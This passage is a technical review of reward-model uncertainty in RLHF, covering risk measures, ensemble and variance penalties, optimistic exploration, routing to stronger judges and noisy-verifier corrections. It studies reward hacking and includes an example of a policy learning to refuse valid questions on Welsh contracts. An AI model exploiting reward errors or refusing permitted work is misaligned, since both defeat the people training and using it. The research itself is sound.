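The adversary multiplies the probability of each reward by e^(−r/β), which is larger for lower rewards, and then rescales. The KL divergence is the average of log Q(r) − log p(r) under Q, so the cost is

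β × KL(Q ‖ p) = −E_Q(r) − β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

Adding the expected reward, E_Q(r), cancels the first term and leaves

effective reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

This is the entropic risk measure from financial mathematics. With β at 1, the average of e^(−r) in the example is 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.586, so the effective reward is −log 1.586, or −0.46. The adversary raises the probability of a reward of −2 from 20% to 93%, which lowers the expected reward to −1.73. The penalty for changing the probabilities adds back 1.27, which gives −0.46.

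### From the mean to the lowest score

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps the adversary from changing it much, so the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty nearly disappears and the effective reward approaches the lowest score.

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−mean/β + variance/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

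effective reward = mean − variance / (2β)

This is the variance rule with λ set to 1/(2β). The rule is only an approximation for other distributions. The table compares the rule with the exact formula for the ten models.

| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation | Adversary's probability for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 27% |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 | 93% |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 | Over 99.9% |
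| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 | Over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the approximation penalises the response too little, because it doesn't account for how far the two low scores lie from the rest. At smaller values of β, it penalises the response far too much. When β is below 0.4, the approximation falls below −2, which is lower than any model's score. The exact formula always stays between the lowest score and the mean.

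Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in a similar ensemble of ten. They still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate is unreliable, with a typical relative error of 71% for five models. They also divide by one less than the number of models when estimating the variance, which would change the table's −0.08 to −0.22 and its −3.92 to −4.49.

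The exact formula has problems with small ensembles too. It tends to set the reward too high because the ensemble may miss rare low scores. If 20% of all the reward models a developer could have trained would give a response a low score, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of including none of them. At small β, a single low score can also dominate the result.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that a developer with a larger ensemble could estimate a correction for asymmetry. In the example, this correction is −1.02/β². At β = 10, the corrected approximation matches the exact value to two decimal places, but at β = 1 it is −1.10, which is further from the exact value of −0.46 than the uncorrected figure. A simpler safeguard is to stop the penalised reward from falling below the lowest score in the ensemble. For distributions with extreme values, Hahami and colleagues suggest using quantiles instead.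 One such measure is the average of the lowest scores, which is 0 for the lowest four in the example.

None of these rules corrects an error that all the models share.

### How strong should the penalty be?

In the formula, β sets both the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's penalty for changing the reward distribution. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two penalties need not have the same weight and say they use one value for simplicity. Their paper is theoretical and reports no training runs, so it provides no evidence that sharing the value works better than tuning λ separately.

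The shared value makes the effect on the policy easy to interpret. The optimal policy weights each response by e^(reward/β), so at β = 1 a reward model's score of 2 implies a multiplier of 7.39, and a score of −2 implies 0.135. The mean score gives the geometric mean of the ten multipliers, 3.32. The pessimistic formula gives their harmonic mean, 0.63, which is much closer to the low values.

Sharing β can also produce extreme penalties. At β = 0.1, the normal approximation multiplies the variance by 5. A variance of 4, about the level found across the ten identically trained models, would lower a response's score by 20 points on a scale from 1 to 20. Part of that penalty would cancel if offsets inflated the variance equally for every response, but a developer could not assume this. Hahami and colleagues note that a separately tuned λ may compensate for a badly calibrated variance, whereas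 the fixed value of 1/(2β) cannot.

### When to raise uncertain rewards

Reversing both signs in the formula gives β log E[e^(r/β)], which equals mean + variance/(2β) when rewards are normally distributed. This raises the reward of uncertain responses. In the example at β = 1, the effective reward becomes 1.78.

Hahami and colleagues derive this version from Bayes' rule. They shift the rewards so that the highest possible reward is 0, then treat e^(r/β) as the probability that a response with reward r counts as optimal. They get the optimistic formula by averaging over the possible rewards, with the reference model as the prior.

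The mean reward estimate would be enough if the uncertainty estimates were right and the developer only wanted the highest expected reward. The reasons to depart from the mean depend on whether anyone will check the responses later. Xie, Foster and colleagues explain in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that trying a response that might be very good either earns a high reward or produces a new label that corrects the estimate. A final policy trained on a fixed dataset gets no such correction. Optimisation also favours high scores, and these are more likely to be overestimates where the reward model is unsure.

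Optimism can greatly reduce the rounds of feedback needed when the reference model rarely writes the best response. Xie and colleagues construct a case with two possible responses in which ordinary online DPO may remain well short of the optimum for ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put both approaches into one objective. They choose the reward function r that minimises

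preference loss(r) − sign × α × J*(r)

where J*(r) is the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could get if r were correct, and α sets the strength of the extra term. The sign is +1 when annotators will label new responses and −1 when the dataset is fixed. A limited dataset usually fits many reward functions about equally well. The positive sign selects one that promises more reward, so the policy tries responses that might deliver it. The negative sign selects one that promises less.

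This avoids having to estimate the uncertainty of each score. Cen and colleagues show that the negative version also corresponds to an adversary that picks the worst reward function for the policy, subject to a penalty for fitting the data badly. They have to fix the average reward of a chosen set of responses at zero, because otherwise adding a constant to every reward would raise J* without changing the fit.

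They tested the method on a simulated choice among ten options and averaged the results over 50 runs. With new feedback and a suitable α, the optimistic version lost slightly more reward than the ordinary method over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. With fixed data, the pessimistic version consistently came closer to the best possible result. These results support using opposite signs for new feedback and fixed data, although choosing among ten options is far simpler than writing text.

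Li, Oh and Li (2025) found in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the theory behind such bonuses can fail. They prove that under the usual KL penalty, adding J* alone leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged. They still count the practical version by Cen and colleagues as encouraging exploration, because of how it uses the fixed set of responses.

Li and colleagues propose a bonus that encourages responses the reference model rarely writes. This avoids the need to estimate the reward model's uncertainty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, models trained with three versions of the bonus averaged 61.9% to 62.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 56.9% for DPO.

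### Using uncertainty only to choose labels

Developers can use uncertainty to explore without changing the policy's reward. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used it only to decide which pairs of responses to label. Their policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small heads estimated the probability that an annotator would prefer one response in each pair to the other, and the researchers requested a label for the pair on which these estimates varied most. They trained the policy on a separate head's score, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

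This method avoids using labels on ties. If every head gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the probabilities don't vary across heads. If half the heads give the first response a 10% chance and half give it 90%, the average is still 50%, but a label would help settle the disagreement. A constant offset in a head's scores doesn't matter, because it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. For one prompt about the sentiment of a passage, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

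With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a standard pipeline that used 200,000 labels collected before policy training. Part of the gain came from updating the policy as labels arrived, rather than from choosing uncertain pairs. The labels came from a larger reward model instead of people. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold reduction in labels at one million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

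*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) finds that reducing uncertainty helps most for behavior that good policies are likely to produce. The most uncertain response is therefore not always the best one to label. A label for a strange response that no good policy would write may improve the reward model without improving the final policy.

### Pessimism compared with rejection

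Pessimism takes a doubtful response's estimated quality into account, unlike rejection by default. At β = 0.5, the normal approximation subtracts the variance from the mean, so a response with a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5 gets 2.5. That is still higher than the reward for a response that certainly deserves 2.

Like rejection, however, pessimism only counts against uncertain responses. A good response of an unfamiliar kind loses reward until new data reduces the uncertainty. If the variance also includes lasting disagreement among annotators, contested responses are penalized too, and more data will not remove that penalty. Hahami and colleagues therefore stress that the variance must track epistemic uncertainty.

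The penalty's effect on the policy depends on the other responses to the same prompt. If every response to a question about a Welsh contract is equally uncertain, each loses the same amount, and their advantages don't change. But suppose the answers have a mean reward of 1.5 and a variance of 2, while a polite refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. At β = 0.5, each answer gets −0.5 and the refusal gets 0.4. The policy learns to refuse, even though the answers have the higher mean, because refusals are closer to the reward model's training data than answers about Welsh contracts are.

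## Does penalising uncertainty prevent reward hacking?

A penalty for uncertainty helps only if the responses that exploit a reward model also have high uncertainty estimates. Even when hacking decreases, the uncertainty estimate may not be the reason. Any penalty that shrinks the differences between rewards makes the policy change less, which gives it less opportunity to exploit errors. Developers can get that effect more easily with a larger KL penalty or by stopping training early. A convincing experiment therefore needs a measure of true quality that is separate from the reward, and a comparison with weaker optimisation.

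### Two early studies of ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed within each ensemble. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. The gold model then scored the responses of a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

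The study optimised these responses in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses, here up to 12,500, and returns the one with the highest reward, without training the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy, using a second network to estimate advantages instead of comparing responses in a group as GRPO does.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Using the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases. With clean labels, the plain mean also prevented it. The mean ignores disagreement, so its gain must come from averaging out individual errors. The penalty was needed only with noisy labels, where the mean overoptimised.

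With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01), which caused no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and the policy then ended with a clearly lower gold score than policies trained with the ensemble.

*Helping or Herding?* reached a more cautious conclusion. Its researchers pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run. Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. The third rewarded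 summaries for being consistent with the source text. The researchers measured quality with a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same data and, as a second opinion, with PaLM 2, a general language model.

On the Reddit task, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model produced summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, according to the larger reward model. Using the mean score of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. Penalising disagreement within the ensemble made little difference, and using the lowest score did worse overall.

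The researchers also examined what the policies wrote after reinforcement learning. About 8% of the assistant replies in the human comparisons contained lists, but roughly 50% did after training with an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When policies were rewarded for factual consistency, their summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Policies trained on individual reward models from the ensemble showed similar patterns, so combining the reward models did not remove these patterns.

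The two studies differ partly because they defined true quality differently. In the first, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the result, so if it favoured long answers, a policy that wrote longer answers would count as better, not as hacking the reward. The reversed labels were also random errors, which don't teach every ensemble member the same wrong rule. Human annotators, by contrast, can have consistent preferences. In the Reddit data, for example, they preferred slightly longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated this preference.

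*Helping or Herding?* also trained each policy roughly to convergence at every KL weight, whereas the earlier study tracked the reward as each policy moved away from its starting point. The policies in *Helping or Herding?* may therefore have had more opportunity to find shared errors. PaLM 2's verdicts also revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did, probably because PaLM 2 had not learned from the same comparisons.

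### Delaying the decline

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* tested its overlap-based penalty in a longer training run. The researchers split their preference data in half. They used one half to train the 8-billion-parameter reward models that supplied the reward, and the other to train a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. They then trained the policy, Qwen2.5-3B, with PPO for about 3,500 steps.

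With an ordinary reward model, the separate model's scores started to fall around step 1,500. Using five ordinary reward models together delayed the fall slightly. With the new reward model and its penalty, the scores peaked higher and started to fall around step 3,000. The method therefore delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

The penalty may not explain the whole delay. Even without it, the new reward model was 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one on each of the four parts of RewardBench. The study also compared the policies after equal numbers of steps, so a policy that changed more slowly would seem to resist hacking for longer. The higher peak is some evidence against this explanation, but a comparison at equal KL divergence from the starting policy would be a better test. The separate reward model was also trained on the same datasets, so it may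 have the same biases and miss some of the hacking.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, combined an ordinary reward with a worst case. Their reward model has five heads, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies what they call the nominal reward, and the lowest of the five rewards supplies the worst case:

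objective = λ × nominal objective + (1 − λ) × worst-case objective

If a response has a nominal reward of 2 and a lowest reward of −1, a λ of 0.4 gives it a combined reward of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2. The combined reward ranges from the lowest reward when λ is 0 to the nominal reward when λ is 1.

Yan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO and measured its accuracy on 16 public benchmarks. After 800 steps, average accuracy was 2.42% higher with λ at 0.4 than with the nominal reward alone, and 2.03% higher with λ at 0.6. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99% and 1.40% respectively. Benchmark accuracy is a more independent measure than another reward model's scores. But most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they may be better at showing whether training damaged existing abilities than whether it made responses more helpful.

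Some of the benefit of penalising uncertainty probably comes from weaker optimisation. Yan and colleagues explain that taking the lowest of the heads' rewards narrows the range of rewards, which brings training closer to using a constant reward, which would leave the policy unchanged. They tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with random numbers for 200 steps. Performance fell most with random rewards, less with the lowest of the random rewards, and least with a constant reward of zero. Random numbers contain no information about which responses are doubtful, so taking the lowest one can help only by limiting the damage from training on them.

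A calculation suggests this is not the whole explanation. The lowest of five independent random rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 0.67, while their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so averaging would weaken optimisation even more. Yet Yan and colleagues found that the mixture with λ at 0.6 beat the mean on most of the benchmarks that training significantly affected. The calculation is only a rough guide because real heads make correlated errors.

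*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* also tested this method, and the policy began to decline at about step 1,500, as early as the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. That doesn't contradict the original result, since Yan and colleagues' main runs lasted only 800 steps. The comparison may also be unfair to their method, because the reward model trained for it was less accurate than the ordinary one on three of the four parts of RewardBench.

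### Choosing familiar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) test more directly whether the uncertainty estimate itself matters. They used best-of-n with Llama-3.2-3B and measured quality by whether the final answers were correct. To estimate uncertainty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The network predicts these features badly when a response is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward.

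They trained this network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems and two harder sets. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy at the best value of n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
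| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

A developer using best-of-n can weaken optimisation by choosing a smaller n. On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% at its best n, while the reward model with the penalty reached 81.1% at n = 512, so the penalty helped more than weaker optimisation could have. On the two harder sets, the reward model with the penalty scored lower at n = 512 than the reward model alone at its best n, so choosing a smaller n would have helped more than adding the penalty at n = 512. With the best n for each, the version with the penalty was about 1 point ahead, which is within the margin of error. Finding the best n also requires some correct answers to check against.

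Yu and colleagues also replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialised network. Without a penalty, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 71.2%. At the penalty weight that worked best for their own method, it was 74.9% with random features and 81.0% with the reward model's features. Most of the gain therefore depended on using the reward model's features rather than on simply having a penalty.

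However, the penalty alone did almost as well as the penalty and reward combined on GSM8K, and better on the harder sets. Picking the most familiar response regardless of its reward worked well because the policy's familiar responses were more often correct. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that using it made the results worse. The experiment is good evidence that unfamiliarity can identify bad responses, but weaker evidence that a penalty makes a poor reward model useful.

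Best-of-n is also an easier test than reinforcement learning because it can only select from responses the original policy generates, while training can make a rare exploit common.

### Reducing the weight of doubtful rewards

A pipeline can also reduce a doubtful response's influence on the update instead of lowering its reward. Pan and colleagues do this for GRPO by treating the width of a response's conformal interval as noise. They subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards, and call the remainder the signal variance. The new advantage is

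advantage = [signal variance / (signal variance + response's noise variance)] × (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

In the example of a request for a brief tip, the useful answer scored 8 and the long answer scored 20. The group's four rewards had a mean of 9 and a variance of about 44. Suppose the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The average noise variance is then about 26, which leaves a signal variance of about 18. The long answer's advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40.

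This does not help the useful answer, whose advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.22 because the unreliable score of 20 still counts fully towards the group mean. Leaving that score out of the mean would fix the problem.

The method shrinks both positive and negative advantages towards zero as the reward model's uncertainty grows. One clear benefit over subtracting a penalty is that an unusual answer with an average score doesn't fall below the mean just because its reward is uncertain. The effect is closer to partly leaving the response out of training than to assuming its reward is low.

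Pan and colleagues claim that their method reduces reward hacking, but they didn't train a policy in their experiments. They tested how well the reward model predicted ratings in three datasets, using the half of the responses it was most confident about. Their model explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. These results support the uncertainty estimate on fixed data, but they don't show what happens when a policy optimises against it. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

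Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained agents with a discount for uncertainty, but in grid worlds and simulated robots rather than on language. In the grid worlds, an agent could collect a misleading reward by visiting a trap or earn a larger reward by reaching the goal. Singha divided each action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among five value estimates and with disagreement among three simulated annotators. Singha measured true performance with a reward hidden from the agent.

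The smallest grid shows the contribution of each part.

| Version | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Five value estimates, no discount | 14.8 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for value disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

Weaker optimisation can't easily explain this result. Dividing every value by the same number would leave the highest-ranked action unchanged, so the discount has to vary between actions. But Singha designed the simulated annotators to disagree about the traps. One gave a trap steady, moderate rewards, while another gave it widely varying ones. The experiment therefore shows that a discount can work when annotators disagree about the exploit, but it doesn't test a trap that every annotator rewards highly.

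An agent that avoided traps didn't necessarily complete the task well. In the largest grid, visits to traps over the last 100 episodes fell by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274, but average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Most of the lost reward had come from traps, and Singha intended the agent to give that up. But the goal was worth 10, so an average of 1.23 doesn't show how often the agent reached it. In the smallest grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but was still negative. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns for this grid, although their averages, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

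The formula would also need changes before a developer could use it with a typical reward model, whose scores can be negative. Dividing an uncertain score of −10 by 2 raises it to −5, so the discount would favour that response over one with a score of −6 and no uncertainty.

### Confident errors

Penalising uncertainty can't prevent reward hacking when the reward is wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low. *Helping or Herding?* suggests that this happens in ensembles because the reward models tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy into such a region. *Helping or Herding?* also warns that dropout may have the same weakness.

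Adding members helps little if their errors are correlated. If n judges have equally variable errors and every pair has the same correlation ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

equivalent independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of about 0.37 between two judges trained from the same model. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.37), or about 2.3, independent judges, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 1 / 0.37, or about 2.7. The study found an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, at which nine judges are equivalent to about 3.1 independent ones.

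The penalty will also be too small, because shared errors don't widen the spread of the scores. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between judges' errors is 0.37, the error of the nine-judge average has a standard deviation of 0.66. A developer who assumed independent errors and estimated this figure from the spread of the nine scores would get about 0.26. Correlated errors are one reason a majority vote of five judges still rejected the capitals of former states.

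Estimates that measure unfamiliarity directly may do better, since a response can be unfamiliar even if every reward model scores it highly. But these estimates can generalise too well. When Yu and colleagues enlarged their prediction network, it reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but was worse at detecting bad answers. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 78.4% to 80.2% with the larger networks and 81.3% to 82.2% with the simpler ones.

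### A second target for the policy

When a pipeline subtracts estimated uncertainty from the reward, the policy can increase its reward by lowering the uncertainty estimate as well as by raising the score. It can therefore exploit errors in either one, by producing responses that wrongly look familiar or responses that wrongly look good.

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, average uncertainty rose during training and then declined. The researchers interpret this as a move from exploration to exploitation. The decline could mean that the policy returned to responses the reward model could score reliably. But true quality, as measured by the separate model, also began to fall late in training, so the policy may instead have found responses that wrongly received both a high score and a low uncertainty. This is plausible because the method's overlap measure can assign low uncertainty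 to extreme scores.

Updating the uncertainty estimate during training might help, depending on the data used. If developers retrained Yu and colleagues' network on the policy's latest responses, a common exploit would become familiar to the network and would no longer be penalised. New human labels for those responses would be more useful, because they can correct the reward as well as the uncertainty.

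### Unusual answers that are good

Penalties also lower the rewards of good but unusual answers. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000 and a short, correct answer to another question 976th. The penalty moved the wrong answer to 996th and the correct one to first. They attribute this partly to format, since the prompt required the final number after a particular marker and only the correct answer put it there. A correct answer in an unusual format would probably have lost rank too.

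Yan and colleagues respond that underrating a response usually does less harm than overrating one. A prompt often has several good responses, so a policy that misses one can still learn another, whereas an overrated response may pull it in the wrong direction. When they trained one policy on the highest of the five rewards and another on the lowest, the second did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. It sometimes improved more slowly at first, but training on the highest reward gradually damaged performance.

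The argument is weaker when a prompt has only one good answer, or when the penalty applies to a whole subject. If every answer about Welsh contracts gets a low reward, the policy has no other good answer to learn. Mixing the nominal and worst-case objectives is meant to limit this problem, and Yan and colleagues warn that optimising for the worst case alone often leads to mediocre results.

The mixture also lets in some errors that using only the lowest reward would exclude. If the nominal head overrates an exploit by 10 points and the lowest reward is correct, a λ of 0.4 still adds 4 points to the exploit's reward. A lower λ would reduce this error but penalise unusual good answers more. The best balance depends on how reliable the reward model is, and Yu and colleagues could tell what worked best on each benchmark only because they had the correct answers. On GSM8K, they got their best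 results by combining the reward with a fairly strong penalty, while on BigBench-Hard they would have done best to ignore the reward model altogether.

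## When should a doubtful case go to a better judge?

Default rules and uncertainty penalties settle a doubtful case using the evidence already available. A pipeline can instead gather more evidence by sending the case to a stronger model, a human annotator or a fuller set of tests, while a scorer that needs little compute handles the clear cases.

Sending doubtful cases to a second judge helps only if that judge is more likely than the first scorer to be right about them. Suppose a cheap scorer is right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of doubtful ones, while a more expensive judge is right on 90% and 80%. If a tenth of cases are doubtful, the scorer alone is right 91.5% of the time and the judge alone 89%. Sending only the doubtful cases to the judge raises accuracy to 93.5%, and costs less than using the judge for everything.

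### Sending on uncertain comparisons

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human preferences. Their model takes two responses together and predicts the difference between their scores, which avoids the problem of constant offsets. It also estimates its uncertainty, using a calculation much like a Bayesian last layer, and this uncertainty grows as a pair looks less like the training data.

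If the uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, compares the two responses. Its verdict then replaces the predicted difference:

first response better: log((1 − ε) / ε)

second response better: −log((1 − ε) / ε)

tie: 0

If ε, a small number, is 0.01, a win counts as 4.6 points, whether the judge found the response slightly or much better. A response's advantage is its average difference from the others in its group, so one of the judge's verdicts can outweigh several predicted differences of a point or less.

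The threshold applies only to epistemic uncertainty, so the cheap model keeps familiar pairs that are about equally good.

The table shows how often the combined system picked the better response on two public test sets. As a control, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Test set | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
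| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending only the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the better judge achieved 86% of the improvement that came from sending every pair. On the benchmark's ordinary chat questions, the reward model and judge together scored 98.3%, compared with 95.5% for the judge alone.

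Uncertain pairs also take the judge longer. When 24.1% of RewardBench pairs went to the judge, the evaluation took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 with random ones. Routing by uncertainty still reached a similar score faster. It took 245 seconds to reach 89.2%, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

The gains in policy training were smaller. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained a policy on about 20,000 prompts with four responses to each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar share of pairs chosen at random. Differences of this size could be due to chance. In another run, the win rate fell to 26.5% when the judge decided a random 6.4% of pairs, even though those pairs had gone to a better judge.

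Even with a fixed uncertainty threshold, the cost of using the better judge varies with the share of pairs sent to it. The same threshold sent 24.1% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 6.6% of pairs during policy training, and that share could rise if the policy began to write less familiar responses. The threshold also misses pairs that the reward model gets wrong with low uncertainty. A developer could look for these errors by also sending the judge a few low-uncertainty pairs.

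### Rechecking only the rejections

Verifiers usually give a pass or a fail with no measure of uncertainty, but a developer may know which verdict is less reliable. Rule-based mathematics checkers, for example, rarely pass a wrong answer, so their rejections are the doubtful cases.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, audited these rejections. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of about 250,000 problems four times, and collected 226,000 correctly formatted answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models then compared each answer with the reference. Both judged 87,000 of the answers correct, which is the 38.5% mentioned earlier. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

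That figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of right answers that the checker rejected. The model wrote about a million answers, so if most of the others passed, the checker rejected only about 10% of the right ones. Even so, these rejections removed much of the training signal. Early in one training run, the checker found no right answer in 50% of groups, compared with 35% for the language models.

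Calling two large models for every rejection would take too much compute during training, so the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to check rejections instead. Whenever the rule-based checker rejects an answer, TinyV is given the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It added 6% to the training time. A version that reasoned before answering performed about as well but lengthened training from 18.7 to 53.7 hours.

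The researchers trained two models on 5,000 problems chosen because the checker had rejected right answers to them. Adding TinyV raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers built from 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points. But the researchers graded those three with the rule-based checker, which may have missed some of the improvement.

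Rechecking only rejections leaves every existing false positive in place and can add new ones. Suppose the rules fail a share a₁ of right answers and pass no wrong ones, while the second judge fails a share a₂ of right answers and passes a share b₂ of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, an answer that either of them can pass has

J = 1 − a₁a₂ − b₂

The recheck therefore raises J only if b₂ is less than a₁(1 − a₂). According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Rechecking its rejections with the language-model verifier discussed earlier (16.2% false negatives, 33.6% false positives) would lower J from 0.90 to 0.65. To raise J, a second judge with the same false negative rate would have to accept fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers.

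Software tests tend to err by passing incorrect programs, so it makes more sense to recheck the passes, for example by running a longer test suite on programs that passed a short one.

### Estimating the error rates instead

A pipeline can also recheck a random sample of rejections and use the results to correct the whole update. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call these rechecks appeals. Suppose the rules pass 600 of 1,000 answers and reject 400. The pipeline appeals 40 of the rejections, and TinyV overturns 10, which suggests that about 100 of the 400 rejections were wrong. If every pass is correct, the estimated false-negative rate is 100 / (100 + 600), or about 14%. The rate can change as the policy changes, so the researchers average the estimate over recent steps.

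They propose two corrections. Let a be the false-negative rate and b the false-positive rate. A right answer earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b. The backward correction reverses this:

corrected reward = (observed reward − b) / (1 − a − b)

If the verifier fails 20% of right answers (a) and passes 10% of wrong ones (b), the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction requires both error rates, and it amplifies noise when J = 1 − a − b is small.

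The forward correction needs only a. It gives each response a weight in the update:

weight = a for a pass, and a − 1 for a fail

If the judge fails 20% of right answers (a = 20%), a pass gets +0.2 and a fail gets −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average −J, or −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability to right ones. The false-positive rate affects only the size of this effect.

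When a reward can take only two values, GRPO's normalisation undoes any rescaling of them, so it would cancel the backward correction. Cai and colleagues therefore pass their corrected values directly to the update.

They tested the forward correction with real checkers on four models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Judge only | Rejections rechecked | Appeals and forward correction |
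|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

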